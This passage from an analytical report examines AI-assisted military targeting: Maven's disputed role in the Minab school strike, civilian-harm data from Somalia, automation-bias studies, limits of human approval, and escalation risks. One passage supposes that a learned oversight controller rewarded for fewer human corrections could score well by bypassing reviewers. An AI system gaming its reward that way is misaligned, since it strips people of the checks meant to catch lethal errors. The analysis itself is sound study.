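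Counts of the dead vary. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. Erfan cites Bloomberg's figure of more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children, and notes that other reports range up to 175. A United Nations mission counted 157 and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. In March, Livingstone cited UN and Iranian officials for a count of at least 168 dead, over 100 of them under 12. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, 182 in total. Livingstone gives the same number, 168, for all victims, so one of the two reports may have confused the number of children with the total.

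### The disputed part played by AI

The earliest reports blamed people. In March, The New York Times quoted US officials who thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and described it as a common human error in wartime. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the base was a deliberate target from a list that Central Command had built over decades, and that AI served mostly to find unknown or moving targets. They said people would have reviewed the target folder in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but had little reason to doubt the entry if they didn't compare new images with old ones.

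Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because software can compare satellite images pixel by pixel and search the internet. That is plausible if the system has current images and is told to look for changes. If reviewers had noticed something odd, they could have asked for such a comparison, but it is unclear whether they did.

Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the unreleased inquiry, gave AI a larger role in its September investigation. It listed outdated intelligence, the staffing cuts and overreliance on Maven as failures that compounded one another. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't. Headlines saying that the Pentagon "blames AI" overstate the finding, which names AI as one of several causes.

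Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited another Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said AI had helped with targeting but thought a person had made the final decision.

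These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. The false entry was in a database that people maintained, and someone had found the mistake seven years earlier. Maven could have recommended the site simply by retrieving that entry. None of the accounts describes a classifier mislabelling an image of the school as a barracks. Palantir's defence is therefore reasonable about the origin of the error, but weaker on why nobody caught it later, because staff who think the software checks for old intelligence have less reason to check for it themselves.

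It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Central Command could have struck only about a tenth as many targets on the first day, and each would have taken more of its analysts' time. But a naval base near the Strait of Hormuz might well have been among those targets, and the commanders who bypassed the warnings did so by choice. Maven's logs could make the answer clearer if they record whether the software proposed the site or a planner searched for it, how long anyone had the folder open, and whether the warning about old data appeared on the screen.

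### The Pentagon inquiry

IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that some US military personnel knew within hours that the target was a school. Cohen reports that analysts finished the first two stages of the standard damage assessment within a week, and that these indicated the United States was responsible. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame.

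In the third stage, the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered this review. Cohen's sources called that unprecedented for a noteworthy strike, and one said the Pentagon was "in damage control". A year earlier, the same kind of review had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had obliterated Iran's capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official gave a different explanation, saying that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

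A general from outside Central Command led that investigation and submitted a first version in April, which Central Command kept. The US official said the report was delayed because the failures went back years, involved several layers of the system and needed further examination. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Trump told Fox News that week, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report". In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report, which had been nearly finished for months, until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest (Crust News, 2026, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*). By 26 November the Pentagon had still not released it.

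Central Command changed its procedures before publication. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), again drawing on Bloomberg, reports that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The command also uses more open-source information and has strengthened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

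These changes address the right problem, but Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases. If it flags an old entry and an analyst agrees, somebody has to change the entry, or the next planner will find the same mistake. The checks will also produce false alarms. If 68 of 1,000 folders are out of date and the software flags 90% of these and 5% of the others, it flags 61 bad folders and 47 good ones. That is a much better ratio than in the launcher example, and a false alarm here takes up some of an analyst's time rather than killing someone. Software that looks for reasons not to strike can therefore be useful at error rates that would be unacceptable in software that looks for targets.

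### The 2019 strike at Barisha

Software can also contribute to an error when its detection is correct. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. Shabibi writes that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

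A man named Barakat was in the vehicle with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, who were driving him home after a day's work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends, blew off Barakat's right arm and partly disabled his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

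If Barakat's account is right, the classifier correctly detected a vehicle. The mistake was to conclude that the people inside were a threat, when the image didn't show who they were. Without Maven, the soldiers might never have noticed them. More accurate detection would not have prevented this strike, and in other cases it could bring more civilians to the attention of people with weapons and little time. It could also reveal a family in the street before a bomb lands, and one strike isn't enough evidence to tell which happens more often.

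### Maven in Somalia

Shabibi's November 2026 analysis, a joint project of the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, looked for a wider pattern in Somalia. Maven arrived there in December 2017, by Manson's account. Bot Mutiny gives the main counts, which cover alleged US strikes in the two years on either side of that date:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
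| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths rose by 54. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Roughly 35 of the additional deaths therefore come from the greater number of strikes and 19 from greater harm per strike.

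Maven may not have caused either increase. Shortly before it arrived, Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and increasingly used private contractors.

The timing suggests that the new rules explain much of the rise in strikes. Amnesty International counted 34 US strikes in 2017 after the declaration, according to SpaceWar, more than in the previous five years combined. Counted from April, when strikes surged, that is a pace of about 45 a year. Amnesty counted 47 in 2018, Maven's first full year in Somalia, so the pace hardly changed when Maven arrived, though it rose steeply in early 2019, with 24 strikes in two months. If Amnesty's and Airwars' counts are comparable, about half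 of the strikes in the "before" column may also have taken place under the looser rules.

The increase in harm per strike is also uncertain because the numbers are so small that chance alone could produce it. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. The US military's own count would not allow any comparison, because US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018 (The Intercept, 2020).

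The analysis appeared in The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The title is accurate but could easily lead a reader to think that Maven caused the deaths. But the article itself acknowledges the other factors and concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, and they provide just as little evidence that Maven increased harm.

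### Whether AI reduces civilian harm

Responding to the Somalia analysis, a Palantir spokesperson said that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Albergotti draws an analogy with self-driving cars, which cause some horrific accidents but far fewer fatal ones overall than human drivers. Researchers can compare cars because they know how far each kind has driven and how many people it has killed. They lack equivalent data for air strikes because the Pentagon rarely discloses which ones used AI and often disputes who died. An early exception came in February 2024, when Central Command's technology chief said that Maven had helped identify targets for strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria. Airwars calls this the first such public statement about individual US strikes.

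The analogy also fails because a self-driving car usually replaces a journey someone would have made anyway, whereas targeting software makes additional strikes possible. Albergotti acknowledges that automation could "make deadly errors at scale". A test would therefore need to measure both harm per strike and total harm, because harm per strike could fall while total harm rose.

The best study would compare strikes prepared with AI to strikes prepared without it, against similar targets, in the same months, under the same rules and with similar weapons. Investigators who didn't know which strikes used AI would count the casualties. Suppose that without AI one strike in seven harms civilians, as in Somalia before Maven, and that AI halves that rate. Researchers would need about 290 strikes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual standard of statistical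 significance. The Somalia data has 64 strikes in one group and 153 in the other. The Iran war has more than enough strikes, but only the Pentagon knows how its staff prepared each one, and nearly all of them may have gone through Maven, leaving too few others for comparison.

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces can't know whether AI helps or hurts unless someone checks what the strikes did. Lewis added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so don't get them. In Lewis's experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error.

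A smaller test would need no new strikes. The Pentagon could take old target folders, including the one for Minab and others that later proved wrong, mix them with sound ones, and test both Maven's new checks and analysts on them, using only the information available at the time. It could then measure how many bad folders each caught, how many sound ones each rejected and how long each took. The test would show whether the changes made since February would have found the school, but not whether AI reduces harm in a whole war.

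## What human approval can and cannot catch

People approved most of the strikes described so far. Senior commanders approved the attack that hit the school in Minab, and Israeli officers approved the names that Lavender marked. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that such approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The protection an approval gives depends on what the approving officer can check.

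### Four claims in one approval

Suppose the software in the shipping case proposes an immediate strike on a vehicle beside a warehouse, and an officer approves it. The officer has accepted four claims at once, each of which takes different information to check: that the vehicle is a launcher, that attacking it is lawful, that striking it is a better use of a missile than the alternatives, and that hitting it now serves the commander's political aims.

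| Claim | What the officer needs in order to check it | A mistake that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is a launcher | Recent evidence from a source the software did not use | The database entry is ten years old |
| Attacking it is lawful | What the vehicle is doing, who is nearby and how much harm to expect | A family lives in the warehouse |
| It deserves the missile | The other targets and the values behind the ranking | Someone rated the fuel store too low |
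| Now is the right time | Any talks, other planned strikes and the enemy's likely reaction | Secret talks began this morning |

A good picture of the vehicle helps an officer check the first claim and part of the second, but not the ranking or the timing. An officer who receives proposals one by one can reject a bad target but can't notice a better one that the software never listed. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, argues that such systems shape a decision before any person takes part in it.

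Approving targets one by one is also a poor way to detect divergence. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that learns to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. Every vehicle it proposes could be a real military vehicle and every strike lawful, so the officer would have no reason to reject any of them. Someone would have to compare several weeks of proposals with the commander's priorities to find the problem.

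People earlier in the process can catch some of what the last officer can't. For *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) observed exercises and spoke to more than fifty military practitioners. Ekelhof argues that people exercise control throughout the targeting cycle, and estimates that intelligence staff do 85 to 90% of the work. NATO's governing council approves broad categories of target before a commander's staff chooses individual ones. But Ekelhof says the council's political guidance is often very broad and vague. The last officer may then assume that someone senior has considered the timing of a strike when nobody has.

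### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about military AI usually describe human involvement using a "loop", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. A person is in the loop if the system can't attack without their approval, and on the loop if it attacks by itself but they can watch and stop it. People are out of the loop if nobody can intervene once the system is running. Maven keeps an officer in the loop, while a Patriot crew supervising auto-fire mode is on it. Israel's Harpy drone comes close to leaving people out of the loop. It flies to an area its operators chose in advance, searches for radar signals that match a stored library of enemy air defences, and dives at the source.

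These labels describe who can stop an attack, but not whether that person has the time or knowledge to realise that they should. An officer in the loop must approve every strike, but may spend only 20 seconds on each, as one officer reported of Lavender. An officer on the loop who only supervises a drone, but has watched the same vehicle on live video for half an hour, is much more likely to notice a mistake.

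*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a Washington Post investigation and concludes that early accounts of human checks on Lavender's output lasting seconds were probably incorrect. The paper attributes the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders chose to accept. In both versions, a human was in the loop.

Approving proposals all day may also make people worse at it. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading*, an opinion piece in Military Times (2026), argues that people whose only task is to approve a machine's actions stop concentrating and gradually lose the skill to supervise it. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) about an army artillery targeter who had been sceptical of the software but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why it had flagged each target.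 This is one person's experience, but the number of targets makes it plausible that others work the same way.

### Minutes per target

According to Manson, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. If twenty reviewers were on duty at all times, they could spend an average of about 29 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, but less than six minutes on each of 5,000. If the twenty were the entire staff and worked eight-hour shifts, each of the 5,000 targets would get less than two minutes. Giving each one half an hour would take 105 reviewers on duty at all times, or 315 people in three shifts.

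Armed forces don't attack every target their software processes. In the first 38 days of the Iran war, US forces hit an average of about 340 targets a day, and twenty reviewers could have spent 84 minutes on each. But a staff that reviews all 5,000 proposals before choosing 340 spends most of its time on targets that nobody will attack. If it reviews only the 340, it has to choose them from unchecked proposals.

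Targets also arrive in bursts. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College paper by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, points out that software could produce thousands of possible targets within seconds from satellite data on an area near an enemy base. If each of 1,000 detections took six minutes to review, twenty reviewers would need five hours to check them all, and by then a mobile launcher could be far away.

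### Two checks on the same data

A command might add a second reviewer to catch what the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of wrong targets. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer misses a tenth of what got past the first, so 1% of wrong targets get through. If both rely on the same database and miss a target whenever the database is wrong, up to 10% get through. In general, the chance that both miss a wrong target is

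$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is each reviewer's miss rate and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. With $p = 0.1$, the two reviewers miss 10 of 1,000 wrong targets when the correlation is zero, 55 when it is 0.5 and 100 when it is 1.

In the worst case, a third reviewer with the same database would catch nothing more. The entry for the school at Minab passed several reviews. A mediocre reviewer with separate data can be more useful than an excellent one without it. If the first reviewer misses 10% of wrong targets, a second who misses 30%, independently of the first, reduces the share that gets through to 3%. A second who misses only 5% reduces it to 5% if the first also misses all of those targets.

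### Experiments on automation bias

Even a reviewer with good independent data may accept a wrong proposal because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubt. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied reliance on AI advice with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the picture hidden.

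In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was correct. Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation.

People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, those in the middle 25%, and those with the most 16%. They attribute the middle group's higher rate to the overconfidence that a little knowledge brings. But the figures include cases where the AI was right and the person was right to switch, so they measure reliance rather than bias. People who were worse at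 the task also relied on AI more. Participants who had failed every practice round changed their answer more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the right answer from the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%, including trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

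Cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when it had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when it was still being tested, while the public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, but the study didn't test this. The public also took part three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools.

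Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they follow bad advice. The figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include rounds in which the participant had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. For the public, it comes from 1,592 trials, and 702 people would have had only about 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice in total.

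Automation bias could be stronger in real targeting than in the survey. Participants gave their own answer before they received any advice, whereas an officer using Maven may see the software's proposal first. The advice was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has approved 500 good proposals in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad. But officers know that a mistake could kill someone, which may make them more careful than the survey participants.

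The experiments also tested whether people followed wrong advice, but not whether they failed to act because a machine gave no warning. The second error is closer to what reportedly happened before the Minab strike, when some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

### Patriot and Aegis

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the deaths partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The Army's practice of defaulting to the automated settings made these failures more dangerous. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who later led the effort to make Patriot operators more vigilant, also blames a mix of human and machine failures.

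The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite kind of mistake in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

Telling crews to trust the machine less might have prevented the Patriot deaths, but it would make another mistake like the Vincennes crew's more likely. In both cases, crews needed a way to judge whether a particular reading was right. Three shootdowns can't show whether Army or Navy practice is safer. To find out, researchers would need to know how many aircraft each system tracked, how often crews overruled it and how often they were right to do so.

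*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines Army and Navy air-defence incidents alongside accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot and Boeing and Airbus aircraft. A summary from CSET, their research centre, concludes that organisations can reduce automation bias but that mishaps can still happen, especially when people are under stress.

### What verifying a target requires

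Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides this duty into four parts. The attacker must gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the target legally counts as a military objective, and confirm that the person or object about to be hit is the one that was checked. Sari calls the last part individuation.

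An officer who approves a proposal within seconds has done little of this and is relying on the people or systems that did the rest. That can be reasonable, since Sari shows that NATO's targeting process spreads the four parts across the analysts, the validation board and the unit that attacks. But the board judges a target as its folder describes it, possibly weeks before the attack. Sari therefore treats verification as a duty that continues until the attack begins.

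The duty also applies to the specific target, not to its category. Even if everyone agrees that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, the vehicle beside the warehouse may be a lorry. If the commander sends an autonomous drone into the valley to look for launchers, people can settle the legal status of launchers beforehand, but the drone has to finish verifying the target because nobody knows in advance which vehicle it will choose.

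The difficulty depends on the weapon. Harpy looks for a hostile radar signal, which is what makes the radar a target. Sari contrasts it with a system modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that uses learned visual features to recognise targets. Such features often accompany a launcher but don't make something a launcher, so a decoy or an unusual lorry could have them too. In Sari's example, the system also has to track the vehicle from recognition to impact, and could switch to a different one by mistake.

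Sari's analysis conflicts with the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which holds that people must make the legal assessments themselves when they activate the weapon, for every strike it might carry out. Sari replies that people can't assess a target that nobody has selected yet. Taken strictly, the ICRC's position would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, a conclusion that some legal scholars accept but the ICRC doesn't claim.

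Sari reads the treaty as allowing a machine to do any of the four parts if it can do them well enough. Other things being equal, people must check a target if they feasibly can and would do so more reliably than the machine. They don't have to if the military disadvantage of the delay would far outweigh any protection the check could add. This test depends heavily on knowing how reliable the machine is, and armed forces seldom publish that.

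The same problem affects the rule against excessive civilian harm, because nobody can estimate the harm from a strike without knowing the target and its surroundings. Sari sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon could send its sensor data to a person who makes the judgment, which takes time. It could make the judgment itself, which current systems aren't good enough to do. Or designers could program it to abort the attack whenever civilians might be at risk. The last option is technically the easiest, but an enemy could then protect its launchers by parking them near houses.

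### Adaptive oversight

Lowrance and colleagues want to concentrate human attention on the targets that need it most. They designed a controller that takes two inputs for each target, the classifier's confidence and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial. The controller then chooses one of three levels of oversight:

- **Maximum:** a person verifies the output of every stage, from detection to the choice of weapon.
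- **Moderate:** software handles these stages unless its confidence or its estimate of the danger to civilians and friendly forces fails a strict threshold, in which case a person inspects the output.
- **Minimum:** software handles everything except the final decision.

An officer always makes the final decision to fire.

The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories. In one example, a risk tolerance of 33 out of 100 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 as half moderate and half high. This gives four combinations, each weighted 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Designers give each combination a score from 0 for minimum oversight to 1 for maximum. If the four scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the weighted average is 0.5. The controller assigns minimum oversight below 0.25 and maximum above 0.75, so this target gets moderate oversight.

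Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 detections. It is confident about 900 of them, of which 2% are wrong, and unsure about 100, of which 30% are wrong. Reviewers who checked only the 100 doubtful detections would see 30 of the 48 errors, with a tenth of the work of checking all 1,000. The other 18 errors would go straight to the officer who makes the final decision.

A classifier can be confident and wrong. Lowrance and colleagues give the example of a model trained on summer pictures but used in winter. If the classifier remained just as confident in the snow but 10% of its confident detections were wrong, 90 errors would skip the early reviews instead of 18. The controller also would not catch an outdated database entry if the classifier correctly recognised the building.

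A commander under fire has good reason to raise the risk tolerance setting, but will then get less help in noticing mistakes. Neither input covers political conditions, although the design allows for more inputs. For instance, a planner could add the distance to a neutral border so that targets near it always get maximum oversight.

Lowrance and colleagues proposed experiments with the controller but reported none. They also suggested replacing its rules with reinforcement learning that would reward the controller when people didn't have to correct its decisions. This reward could also be badly chosen, because people make fewer corrections when they check less. The controller might score well by bypassing reviewers or sending targets to officers who approve everything.

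### Independent data and earlier review

Giving reviewers separate data addresses errors they would otherwise share with the software. A reviewer could receive the location of the supposed launcher and a fresh image, without the software's label, and record a judgment before seeing the proposal. Disagreements would go to a third person. This takes longer than clicking "accept", but a staff could do it for a random sample of targets to estimate how often the usual review goes wrong.

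Explanations from the software are a less certain remedy. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want systems to keep readable records of their reasoning, which would help investigators after a mistake. But Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. The research also suggests that the best designs make users verify the output independently. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want people to review each target carefully at every stage. With four stages and 5,000 targets a day, the twenty reviewers would have less than a minute and a half for each review.

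The ranking is easier to check before a campaign than during it. Suppose the software uses a table of 40 values, one for each type of target. A group that included a diplomat and an intelligence analyst could spend an hour on each value and finish in a week. They could run the software on an invented target list, change the value of fuel stores, and see which targets moved up. An officer who later has six minutes to look at one launcher can't do any of this. Early review won't catch later changes, such as the start of secret talks, so somebody who knows about the talks must also be able to suspend or change the list during the campaign.

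### Limits on area and duration

The ICRC also calls for limits on where and for how long an autonomous weapon may operate. Suppose a drone searches 20 square kilometres for six hours, and five civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre every hour. If its classifier wrongly flags 5% of the 600 vehicles it encounters, it produces 30 false targets. If the drone were limited to five square kilometres and one hour, it would encounter 25 vehicles and wrongly flag about one.

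The tighter limits would also reduce the number of launchers the drone finds, so the share of its flags that are wrong might stay the same. The main advantage is that people can study a small area properly before they launch it. They can look for houses, check whether a school bus uses the road, and ask whether any talks are planned in the next hour. They are much less able to predict what will happen across a whole valley by evening.

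### Human mistakes and the cost of delay

Human judgment can fail even when every source agrees. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger leader, describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan. After twenty hours of fighting, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave the order to fire, and the platoon wounded two of its own men.

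Ramos thinks AI that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still opposes letting machines decide in close ground combat, where soldiers must infer people's intentions. One incident can't show whether soldiers or machines would make fewer mistakes. This one is a good argument for software that gives people reasons to doubt, but a weaker argument for leaving the final decision to a tired officer under fire.

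Slow approval can also lead to deaths. Suppose software proposes 100 strikes on launchers, 90 of them correct and 10 wrong. Each wrong strike kills four civilians, and each launcher that escapes kills one sailor on average. Approving everything immediately kills 40 civilians. A review that catches eight of the errors but lets 20 launchers escape leads to 28 deaths, eight civilians and 20 sailors. If the delay lets 50 launchers escape, 58 people die. This calculation counts civilian and military deaths equally, which the law of war does not, but it shows why a commander might reasonably resist a longer review.

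The argument for speed is strongest in missile defence. The Phalanx gun, which protects ships from incoming missiles, searches, tracks and fires by itself because the crew may have only seconds. Sari notes that armed forces have so far used such systems mainly against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. A mobile launcher about to fire is a harder case, because waiting is dangerous but civilians may be close by. For fixed targets on a planned list, urgency is usually a weak excuse. The building at Minab had been in US databases for years, and an hour spent checking it before the war would have delayed very little.

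## How a machine-selected strike can escalate a conflict

Most wrong strikes don't widen a war. For one to do so, the enemy has to work out who carried it out, see it as crossing a limit and choose a larger response, and the attacker then has to retaliate. If each of these four steps has a 50% chance of happening, the chance that all four happen is about 6%.

A fast campaign can start the chain many times. Suppose one strike in 1,000 hits something the enemy considers off limits. At the pace of the Iran war, that would be 13 such strikes in the first 38 days, with a 57% chance that at least one completes the chain. This calculation unrealistically treats the 13 strikes as independent. An enemy that ignored the first might ignore the rest, or it might lose patience after several.

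Nobody appears to have traced a documented escalation to a learned targeting system. Armed forces seldom disclose which strikes used one, so a case could exist without outsiders knowing. For now, the evidence comes mostly from strikes that people chose and from experiments on how people respond to attacks.

### Crossing a limit the enemy cares about

In the earlier example of the three fuel stores, the enemy tolerated the loss of two but widened the war over the third. Software can start that sequence only if its target values leave out the limit and the officers who approve the strikes don't know about it. The enemy also has to conclude that the attacker meant to cross the limit. Finally, it needs some way to escalate, which an army already fighting at full capacity may lack.

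Escalation would most likely start with a target whose strategic value the system scored wrongly, because each strike would pass review on its own. A cap on the number of strikes could interrupt the escalation, and so could the enemy's leaders if they played down their loss.

Ukraine tested a limit of this kind on 1 June 2025, when drones launched from trucks near Russian air bases attacked nuclear-capable bombers. Gough (2025), in *Beyond borders, Below Thresholds*, estimates that around 15 aircraft were hit; Ukrainian officials first reported more than 40. People chose the targets, but some drones used AI to finish the mission along a preplanned route after losing their signal, according to the Ukrainian security service, quoted in Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes*.

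Russia did not use nuclear weapons. The following week, it attacked with nearly 500 drones and missiles, which the Soufan Center (2025) describes as a direct response and an unprecedented escalation. Gough, however, writes that there was no major response. Both descriptions could be fair if the attack was a larger version of what Russia was already doing.

One Atlantic Council analyst concluded that people exaggerate the risk of nuclear escalation from conventional attacks. Gough is more cautious, because bombers matter less to Russia's ability to retaliate than missile silos and submarines. Ukraine's attack on nuclear-capable bombers brought no nuclear response, and Ukraine might wrongly infer that silos and submarines are also safe to attack. A system that learned target values from past strikes could make the same mistake, because its data would include the bomber attack but perhaps no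 attacks on silos.

At a workshop in February 2025, before the attack, about 15 experts estimated a 23% chance that Ukraine would deliberately damage a Russian nuclear-capable missile or launch platform by the end of 2026. Their estimate did not cover the chance of a nuclear response. Gough adds that exaggerated damage reports, like the early count of 40 aircraft, could increase the pressure to retaliate after a future attack.

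### Conventional strikes on nuclear command systems

Some military systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, a situation specialists call entanglement. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) cites Russia's Iskander launcher, whose missiles can carry either kind of warhead, and US early-warning satellites, which detect both kinds of attack.

Conventional planners have good reasons to attack command systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) uses the term "incidental attacks" for strikes meant to weaken an enemy's conventional operations that also damage its nuclear command. NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* predicts that limited or reversible attacks on command systems will be tempting early in a crisis, partly because other countries seldom see them. Software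 that ranks targets by how much the enemy depends on them would tend to put these systems near the top.

Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, describe three ways in which such a strike could lead towards nuclear war:

- **Crisis instability:** the country under attack fears losing its nuclear forces. It might disperse its missiles or threaten nuclear use, and in an extreme case it might fire first.
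- **Misinterpreted warning:** it takes the strike as preparation for a nuclear attack that isn't coming.
- **The damage-limitation window:** it expects no immediate nuclear attack, but fears it will soon lose the satellites and radars it would need to destroy the enemy's missiles if the war turned nuclear later.

In each case, the country has to believe that the strike threatens something essential to its nuclear plans and that waiting would make matters worse. Backup radars and communication links weaken both beliefs. National policy matters too, since China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, while Russia and the United States reserve that option.

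Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, doubt that such strikes would lead to nuclear war. They argue that a country under attack has many better choices than starting a nuclear war or losing its weapons, and note that countries have attacked dual-capable systems, and fought with them, without any nuclear use. This is good evidence that escalation usually stops before nuclear use, but it is weaker evidence about a war between two nuclear powers in which one disables the other's nuclear command, because there have been few comparable cases.

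In the nearest recent case, the attacker had no nuclear weapons. Ukrainian drones attacked Russian early-warning radars at Armavir and Orsk in May 2024. Satellite images confirmed damage at Armavir but not at Orsk, according to the Arms Control Association. *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* (Acton, 2024) explains that the Armavir radar could probably detect some of the missiles Ukraine was firing at Crimea, so attacking it had a modest military benefit. The Orsk radar was too far away to affect the war, but a table that scored early-warning radars by type would give both the same value.

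Russia's nuclear doctrine allows for nuclear use after conventional attacks on its nuclear command system. Acton thought such use unlikely, and in early June 2024 saw no sign of a Russian response. Acton thought Russia was more likely to respond to further attacks with a nuclear threat or a higher alert level, meant to deter Ukraine.

Escalation is again most likely to start with a misvalued target, and almost as likely to start with an error. Acton and colleagues note that some Chinese nuclear missiles look much like conventional ones, and that the DF-26 reportedly has a single version that can carry either warhead. Even if a classifier labeled every DF-26 correctly, the image would not show which warhead each missile carried.

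### A command bunker ranked first

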